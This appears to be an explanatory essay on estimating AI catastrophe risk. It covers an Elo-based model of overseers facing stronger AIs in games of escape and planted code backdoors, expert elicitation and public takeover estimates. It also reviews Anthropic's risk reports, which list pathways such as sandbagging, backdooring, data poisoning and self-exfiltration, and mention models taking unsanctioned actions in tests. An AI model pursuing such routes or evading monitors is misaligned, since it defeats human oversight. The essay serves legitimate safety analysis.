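The method is still poor at detecting rare disasters. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that become possible only when a model gains new abilities or tools.

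### A model of weak overseers and strong systems

Engels and colleagues, an MIT group that includes Tegmark, model what happens as AI systems become more capable. They treat oversight as a game between two AI systems. The Guard is a trusted overseer, and Houdini, which is usually more capable, tries to defeat the oversight.

They rate both players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score at a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

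1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues give each AI model two domain scores in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and relate them to a general score, which measures overall ability. Models below some minimum general score can't play properly, so their domain scores stay flat. Above that minimum, domain scores rise in a straight line with the general score until models play as well as anyone can, and then become flat again. The researchers saw all three phases in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

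The slope of the middle part matters most for forecasting. With a slope of 1, each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the Guard's line is steeper than Houdini's, AI progress favors the overseer.

A developer might use a chain of overseers instead of a single one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues assume that every step has to succeed and that the steps are independent, so the probability of success for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for the steps:

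P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Let A be the gap in general scores between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the gap between their domain scores. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the Houdini at each step leads its Guard by D − A + A/n points. D − A is Houdini's lead over a Guard of equal general ability, and A/n is the extra lead it gets from being one step more capable. The chain therefore succeeds with probability

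P = [1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400)]^(−n)

With a general gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

| Domain gap | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 56% |

In the top row, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. Splitting the gap in two raises each step's success rate to 24%, but both steps have to work, so the chain succeeds only 5.8% of the time. In the bottom row, the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability. Each of two steps then succeeds 76% of the time, and the chain succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step. Adding a third step makes each step more likely to succeed but slightly lowers the chain's success rate.

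Adding overseers therefore helps only if the task favors the overseer, and even then there can be too many.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and fitted a line to the scores for each role. They then extended the lines to a 400-point gap in general capability and calculated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
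|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden adversary in a group | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately planted flaw in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. A player acting at random almost never wins the other three games, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is the best form of oversight.

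Engels and colleagues report in their online summary that success in the games falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. They conclude that developers need oversight that favors the overseer from the start and favors it more as AI improves.

### The Compton constant and Tegmark's 90%

In terms of this model, the Compton constant (the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI) is

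p_c = 1 − P

where P is the probability that the whole chain of oversight succeeds. Engels and colleagues write that the win probability in their formula serves as an estimate of the chance that AI escapes, and their online summary repeats this. But the formula gives the Guard's probability of winning, so the chance of escape is one minus it. Taken literally, their wording would put the chance of escape in Wargames at 9.4% instead of 90.6%, and better oversight would make the Compton constant go up.

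Even after this correction, the games give the chance of escape only for an AI that tries to escape, because the researchers instructed every Houdini to try to win. If a superintelligent AI had a 20% chance of trying, a 90.6% chance of success would add about 18 percentage points to the Compton constant. The rest of the constant would come from losses of control that involve no deliberate attempt.

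The failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are very close to the 90% that Tegmark gave The Guardian for an existential threat from highly advanced AI. This may be a coincidence, since the newspaper doesn't explain how he got the number, and an existential threat is a different event from losing a game. The rates for the other two games are 86.5% and 48.3%, and a different ability gap would have changed all four. Unless Tegmark publishes the calculation, his 90% is best read as a personal degree of belief.

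### The half-life of control

A superintelligent AI would probably have more than one opportunity to escape. Engels and colleagues therefore extend the model to repeated episodes of oversight, any of which could end in a permanent loss of control. If each episode fails with probability p and one occurs every τ years, the probability that people are still in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

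This is the fleet formula again, with episodes in place of runs. The control half-life is the time at which that probability has fallen to one half:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the half-life is 6.6 episodes. People then have an even chance of keeping control for 6.6 years if there is one episode a year, but for less than seven months if there is one a month. With p = 0.01, the half-life is 69 episodes.

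When the risk per episode, p, is small, the half-life is about 0.69/p episodes, so halving p roughly doubles it. Holding episodes half as often also doubles the half-life in years, and may be easier. A company could, for example, release a new generation of models every two years instead of every year.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but p would rise if AI systems improved faster than their overseers. Suppose p starts at 1% and doubles with each episode. The probability of still being in control falls below one half after six episodes, compared with 69 if p stayed at 1%. A team that measures a low p for today's system can therefore say little about the long run without knowing how p changes as systems become more capable.

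Uncertainty about p has the opposite effect. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, it averages 10%, but people have a 59% chance of still being in control after 6.6 episodes, compared with 50% if p is known to be 10%. The half-life rises to nearly 11 episodes. People who have kept control through many episodes also have some reason to think p is at the lower end, as long as later systems resemble the earlier ones.

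### How far the projection can be trusted

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025. The models they used had general scores from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. Their main results are for a gap of 400 points, which is wider than that spread, so the results depend on the fitted lines staying straight beyond the observed scores.

A modest error in a slope makes a large difference to the projected odds. In one example, Houdini's general ability is 400 points above Guard's, and oversight is a single step in which players of equal ability would be evenly matched. If Houdini's slope is 1, oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the slope is 0.5, Houdini's lead in the game is only 200 points and oversight succeeds 24% of the time. If the slope is 1.5, the lead is 600 points and oversight succeeds 3% of the time. Houdini might also reach the flat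 part of its curve, where extra intelligence no longer helps, though the projections for the four games assume that neither player does.

The general scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which chatbot's answer they prefer. A model can gain points there by writing in a style people like without becoming better at escaping or at catching another model. Engels and colleagues recognize the scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence, and suspect this explains some outliers in their counting game.

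Models also played the adversary because researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues suggest that training models for the role would be more realistic, but the companies that own many of the models don't allow them to be retrained this way. A model with its own reasons to escape might try harder than one playing a role, or it might wait for an opportunity that a short game does not offer.

A win rate can combine different abilities. In Backdoor Code, Houdini has to write a backdoor that works and hide it from the Guard. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but the Guard was no more likely to miss those than working backdoors from weaker models. Houdini's improvement in this game therefore came from better programming, not better concealment. If future models write working code almost every time, they will have little room left to improve this way. The straight line may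 then overestimate how much more dangerous they become, though it may not if they also learn to hide flaws better.

In Wargames, a language model determines what happens and who wins, so the result depends partly on that model's assumptions about how an AI might escape. Engels and colleagues also note that planning an escape in the game differs significantly from planning one in reality.

The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful. The researchers tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the odds for chains of them. In the example with two steps that each succeed 76% of the time, the chain succeeds 58% of the time if the steps are independent. If the same blind spot determines the outcome of both steps, the chain succeeds 76% of the time, because a chain that passes one step will pass the other. If failures tend to occur at different steps, success could fall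 as low as 52%. Multiplying the success rates could also greatly overestimate the chain's success if a model that deceived its overseer at one step became the trusted overseer at the next, because the Guard and Houdini might then be working together.

Engels and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but no replication with newer models appears to have been published. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the work and describes its own contribution as complementary. It develops a protocol, with formal guarantees, that limits what an AI agent does during use. It does not project how oversight scales or test whether the lines from 2025 still hold.

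Part of that test would be fairly simple. Researchers could use the old lines to predict how 2026 models will score in the same four games, publish the predictions, and then run the games. Williams and colleagues did something similar for misbehavior rates when they fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results. If the new scores fell far from the lines, the figures for a 400-point gap would lose their support. If they fell close, the lines would be more credible over a wider range of ability, but researchers would still need to find out whether winning these games is closely related to escaping real containment.

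## Using expert judgement and allowing for mistakes in the analysis

Some of the numbers in a risk model can't be measured by experiment, such as how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if AI made it easier, or how often a superintelligent AI would try to escape. A team that needs these numbers has to ask experts. When experts discuss a question as a group, they tend to drift toward the view of whoever speaks first or most confidently. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists, is meant to prevent that.

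### Two rounds of questions

For their models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI chose the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version of the older Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the others' answers, and then answer again. They recruited nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete one stage of the attack with help from an AI system that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty.

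1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a best guess, a lower and an upper limit, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the limits.
2. Discuss. The experts compare their answers and reasons. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting events, led this discussion for SaferAI. It is supposed to bring out disagreements and misread questions, and nobody has to give in.
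3. Estimate. Each expert answers again.
4. Aggregate. The organizers combine the second set of answers.

The stated confidence matters because two identical ranges can mean different things. Suppose two experts both guess 20% with limits of 10% and 40%, but one is 90% sure the true value lies in that range and the other is only 60% sure. A common fix is to stretch the less confident expert's range in proportion. Going from 60% to 90% confidence puts each limit one and a half times as far from the guess, so the limits become 5% and 50%.

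Murray and colleagues then fit a curve to each expert's figures and use all the curves in their simulation, so disagreement among the experts widens the final range.

Estimating one scenario this way took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team also tried language models as substitute experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the models roughly matched the people on probabilities but were more conservative about quantities such as the number of attackers. This is useful for reproducing expert opinion cheaply, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. Some of them complained that the hacking problems had little to do with the stage of attack they were supposed to estimate.

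### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked the SaferAI team whether all this detail was worth it. He suspected that experts would give a better estimate of the total risk if they saw everything known about an AI model and estimated the total directly. As Jackson and colleagues also noted, multiplying the factors ignores how they affect one another, which an expert estimating the total can take into account.

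The team replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. Roger's best point, made in response, was that experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. Organizers who choose one formula for everybody then hide that disagreement.

In the ransomware example with AI, multiplying the factors gave $57.6 million a year. An expert might accept every factor and still expect $150 million, because the first successful attacks would draw in new groups. Her answers to the narrow questions would not reveal this higher estimate or the reason for it.

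The SaferAI team's best point was that experts who give different totals may have different events in mind. One may be thinking of a few large ransoms and another of thousands of small ones. If the question is narrow, the organizers can make sure that everyone interprets it the same way, so any remaining spread is a disagreement about the facts. Planners can also see where the risk comes from in a detailed model, but not in a single total. Roger wanted experts to explain their totals, which would recover some of that information.

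There is little evidence on whether breaking questions up produces better estimates. The team cited a textbook that draws on studies from 1988 to 1996, which favored breaking them up, but acknowledged that those results might not apply to its models. It would like to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. That plan seems right. In the example above, the gap between $57.6 million and $150 million would give the organizers a reason to ask what their formula had left out. Until somebody runs the comparison, narrow questions seem better for choosing between safeguards, while Roger's objection matters more when deciding whether to proceed, because that decision depends on the total.

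Philosophers have broken up the largest question in a similar way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

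Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each estimate assumes that the earlier ones have failed, so the probabilities of failure can be multiplied without assuming independence. If each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6.25%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

Uncertainty about the steps also makes the distribution of the total risk lopsided. Suppose someone thinks each of the four steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, and that knowing one of these chances wouldn't help her estimate the others. Her average chance of destruction is 6.25%, but there is a 69% chance that the true risk is below 1% and a 6% chance that it is 66%. The average is the right number for calculating an expected loss, but she would still learn a great deal by finding out which of these situations she is in.

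### Public estimates of different events

Four well-known people appear to disagree widely about the danger of AI. As mentioned earlier, Tegmark puts it at 90% and LeCun considers it negligible. The other two gave their views in late 2026.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Maxwell (2026) quotes his post in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. He considered the risk from existing models low. According to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he did not spell out how it would happen, so nobody can examine the reasoning behind his estimate.

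Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. In November he told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. In a Toronto lecture a week earlier, described by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the condition as AI labs failing to take proactive steps.

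| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 90% | A highly advanced AI poses an existential threat | None given | Somebody builds such an AI |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | None, so it allows for some slowing down |
| Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible |
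| LeCun | Negligible | People lose control of a superintelligent AI | None given | None given |

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems control what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them, just as one person couldn't stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require that. Hubinger considers an event in which everyone dies.

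Christiano and Tegmark might agree completely. If a fifth of takeovers killed everyone, Christiano's 50% would imply a 10% chance of extinction. Tegmark's 90% assumes that someone builds such an AI. A person who accepted that figure, but saw only a 10% chance of anyone building one in the next decade, would put the risk from it over that decade at 9%.

Christiano's remarks imply a conditional estimate closer to Tegmark's. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% without a slowdown implies a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists.

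LeCun seems to disagree with the others, but his "negligible" doesn't belong in the table because it could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and a planner would treat those differently. Cappelen and colleagues' totals don't belong there either, because they cover the next few thousand years and exclude outcomes in which AI rules but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

A team has to get all its experts to answer the same question before combining their estimates. Otherwise, it could end up averaging numbers as different as one person's chance of a car crash this year and another's chance of dying in a crash if she drives drunk.

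### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts have done that and still give estimates of 1%, 10% and 90%. There are several ways to combine these estimates, and they give very different results.

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, or 34%.

To find the geometric mean of the odds, we first convert each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. The three probabilities become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 9. Their product is 1/99, and its cube root is 0.216. Converting that back into a probability gives 0.216/1.216, or 18%.

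The geometric mean of the probabilities is the cube root of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 10%. This method has a serious defect, which is that the chances of the event happening and not happening don't add to 100%. The geometric mean of the chances that it doesn't happen (99%, 90% and 10%) is 45%, which leaves 45% unaccounted for. Scaling the two results up so that they add to 100% gives the event an 18% chance again, so there is little reason to prefer this method to the geometric mean of the odds.

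| Rule | Combined estimate | Best budget in the spending model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34% | $35 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | $29 million |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 10% | $23 million |

The last column uses the earlier formula, with a loss of $1 billion and k at 0.1. The highest estimate is about three and a half times the lowest, but the highest budget is only one and a half times the lowest. The choice of estimate matters more to a team with a fixed limit of 20%, because the arithmetic mean is above the limit and the other two are below it.

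The arithmetic mean makes sense if the team thinks one of the experts is right and has no idea which, as with the three equally likely starting odds in the spending model. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to confident answers at either extreme. If the first expert says 0.001% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 34% to 33%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 18% to 2%. If any expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero. Giving one expert that much influence is reasonable if she has strong evidence but dangerous if she is overconfident. Overconfidence seems the greater worry for a catastrophe that nobody has seen, so the arithmetic mean is the safer default for a budget.

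No rule for combining experts' estimates removes an error that all the experts share. If all three learned from the same few papers, their estimates are closer to one independent opinion than to three. The organizers should also report the original answers, because a combined estimate of 18% could come from three people who all said 18% or from three who disagreed widely.

### What is known about forecasters' accuracy

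As with election forecasts, we would need many outcomes to check these estimates. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one.

Even a one-year estimate of takeover risk takes a long time to test, and we might not survive a takeover to learn from it. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10% chance of takeover every year, another says 1%, and we start out trusting them equally. A year without a takeover is 90% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is. After one such year, our confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to 52%. It would take about 31 such years to reach 95%.

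The best available evidence is indirect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with superforecasters and subject experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had come due when the institute later scored them, so the scores did not show whose long-term estimate to trust. Both groups had underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Extinction forecasts that relied on such slow progress need revising, though faster progress alone doesn't show how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

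A developer could test its experts' judgement by regularly asking them to predict small failures, such as how many times its agents will go outside their limits next quarter. After a year or two it would know who tends to guess too low. Skill at predicting small failures may not carry over to an irreversible loss of control, but the developer would have reason to give less weight to estimates from experts whose predictions were badly wrong.

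### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a team skips the experts and calculates a very low probability from a fault tree or a proof. That number is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

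P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to add the rest.

Suppose the team calculates a 1 in 100 million chance of losing control, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If it does, the team would put the chance of losing control at 1%. The possibility of a mistake therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall estimate. The possibility that the calculation is sound adds only about 1 in 100 million, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated figure.

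Improving the calculated figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Checking the argument or adding a second one would help far more. If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total falls to about 2 in 100 million. But arguments, like safeguards, can fail from a common cause. If both rely on a single assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total can't go below about one in a million.

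Is 1 in 1,000 a fair guess for the chance of a serious mistake? Ord and colleagues collected evidence from several fields:

- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions were for honest errors.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and copying.
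- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depended on it.

Many of these mistakes would not overturn a paper's conclusion, so the 11% is too high for this purpose. The retraction rates are probably too low, since many flawed papers are never retracted. On these figures, 1 in 1,000 is a somewhat generous estimate for a long and novel argument.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds, one of which is mistakes in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. *AI Survival Stories* contains a harmless example. Cappelen and colleagues report a 24% to 81% chance of destruction for someone who gives each of the four ways to survive a chance between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴.

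Other mistakes are in the model, the simplified description to which people apply a theory. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It was designed at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. According to Ord and colleagues, they understood the physics, but their model left out the part played by lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

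The theory can also be wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for radioactive heating, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. There is no settled theory of superintelligent AI, so a team should worry most about this kind of mistake in an argument about containing such an AI.

One safety argument in the collider debate was flawed. An analysis behind the Brookhaven collider's safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected for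 this and arrived at an even lower limit, one in a trillion per year. The experts who approved the collider had missed the flaw, though it turned out not to matter.

When the stated odds of a disaster are extremely low, the real risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the analysis is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. His published analysis instead gave three arguments that the collider was safe, each of which would hold even if the ones before it failed. Those arguments are better evidence of safety than the tiny probability.

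The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A team can instead work backward from the risk it is willing to accept to find how low this term must be, which gives people who disagree about the risk a specific number to debate. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, the risk has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were wrong, the chance of disaster given a wrong argument would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low number. Physicists might reply that they had, because a flaw in one safety argument doesn't create a mechanism for destroying the Earth.

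Allowing for mistakes in the analysis raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one. An estimate of 1 in 100 million can hardly be any lower, so possible mistakes push the total up. In the Wargames experiment, the projected chance of an escape was 90.6%. Someone who gives that projection a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise say 10%, should put the chance of an escape at about 50%. An estimate that already reflects someone's doubts about her own reasoning, as a personal 10% should, needs no further correction.

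### False precision

Gold objects that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, most people wrongly assume it is an expert estimate like any other. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a related objection to a style of argument in which someone assigns a claim a probability of, say, 1% and then points out that 1% of an enormous loss is still enormous. It calls for extensive argument for surprising claims instead of "manufactured probabilities".

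This second objection is a good one, and it applies to the earlier calculations in which a loss of $1 trillion justified almost any cheap safeguard. That conclusion holds only if the probabilities at the low end have some support, because the size of the potential loss is not evidence for an estimate of 1%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the demand for better numbers by pointing out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. When people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with imprecise and contested judgments. An AI developer is in that position each time it decides whether to release a model.

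Retelling an estimate can add some false precision. Christiano said the risk was more like 10% than 1%, which is a statement about the order of magnitude. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is a fair summary as a headline, but it drops the comparison with 1% that showed how rough he meant to be. Maxwell's headline changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%", whereas *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) kept the "over". Maxwell's summary also added "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.

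A team can protect its own estimates by writing down a range and the assumptions behind it. For the coding agent, it might report:

We estimate a 2% to 20% chance of at least one unapproved transfer during a year of internal use, assuming about 100 attempts and a correct list of approved servers. The number of attempts comes from our logs, but two engineers guessed the list's error rate.

A reader can now see which part is weakest and offer to check the list. Ranges can also mislead. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the reactor study's stated error range was too narrow. It helps to give the confidence level and to have someone outside the team try to think of cases that would fall outside the range.

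How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. The $20 million program in the earlier example halves the chance of a $1 billion failure, so it is worth buying whenever that chance is above 4%. An estimate of 5 to 50% is enough to justify the program, despite being very wide, because the whole range is above 4%. A range of 2 to 6% is much narrower but doesn't settle the decision, because the chance could be on either side of 4%.

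Sometimes a planner needs to know only how much the work would change the odds. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That number is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But it depends on the 0.1%, which is no easier to measure than the risk itself.

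## How Anthropic argued that its risk was low and what reviewers found

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, along with its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews developers' safety claims, has examined the reasoning about misalignment three times. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that they knew of no similar document from another leading developer.

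### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman and colleagues considered the risk that a model, acting on its own, would take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic has updated the rating several times since.

| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
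| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Its June rating was "very low", but the summary of the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, mistakenly gave the risk as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it to match the main text. Seven weeks after the correction, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most of the press coverage led with this change.

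The models had hardly changed. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk as very low for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall. But Anthropic had learned of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, and in a later system card it attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty after those disclosures. According to the August report, the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". But as in the spending model, a small chance of a much larger risk raises the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

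### What harm the August report counts

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is about a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research.

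Anthropic considers eight pathways, which fall into four pairs.

| What the model would undermine | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort in general; undermining particular projects |
| Future models | Planting backdoors in code; poisoning training data |
| The developer's control over it | Copying itself to outside computers; running inside the company without permission |
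| Other organizations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

The two pathways in the third row are closest to a loss of control. Anthropic considers them the most likely routes to irreversible harm from models used inside the company. In the other six, a model could do damage while staff were still able to switch it off.

The rating therefore describes the expected harm from a catastrophe, not the probability of a containment failure or loss of control. A break-in during a test affects the rating only to the extent that it makes a catastrophe more likely, or reveals something about the model that does.

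### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic first sets aside two sources of harm that it considers small. The first is misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately. Anthropic argues that people would rarely have a motive to do this and would have to get past its monitoring. The second is harm through a route outside the eight pathways. Anthropic's main argument is that its staff looked carefully for other routes, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Lewis's panel found the same gap in fault trees.

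The remaining harm comes from unintended misalignment that acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides this misalignment into known misalignment, which people have already observed, and two unknown kinds. The unknown kinds are pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behavior across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

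For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is roughly the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, times the probability that the safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
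| Unknown, context-dependent | Combined with harm | Low expected harm | Likely |

Each row depends on a different argument. For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the models' bad behavior so far comes from trying too hard to complete a task, and it considers this behavior concerning but not catastrophic. It made this judgment before reviewing the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the July test at the UK AI Security Institute.

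Anthropic has only modest confidence that safeguards would prevent harm from pervasive misalignment, so its argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out because tests may never produce the situation that triggers it. Anthropic relies partly on the view that current models are not capable enough to carry out everything a catastrophe would require without making a mistake.

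The claim that safeguards are "likely" to work depends on several likely steps all succeeding. For reversible harm inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would probably happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that staff would probably then prevent the harm. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all four succeed 66% of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 41%, which is too low to call likely.

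Safeguards can also be missing altogether. According to The Next Web, filters meant to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons were off for eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. These filters guard against misuse by people, not misalignment, but for both risks, an estimate of how often a safeguard fails should include the chance that it isn't running.

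### The claim that carries the most weight

The first of Anthropic's eight main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them and prevent harm. This claim supports most of the factors in the table, though it isn't one of them. Anthropic often argues that a serious problem is unlikely because it would have seen signs of one and has not. The absence of signs would be much weaker evidence if a model could hide them.

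Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned. If tests would reveal this 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the model has strong covert capabilities and tests would reveal the misalignment only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Someone who is 90% confident that the model lacks such capabilities should estimate about 1.4% after a clean result, more than double the 0.6% they would estimate if they were certain.

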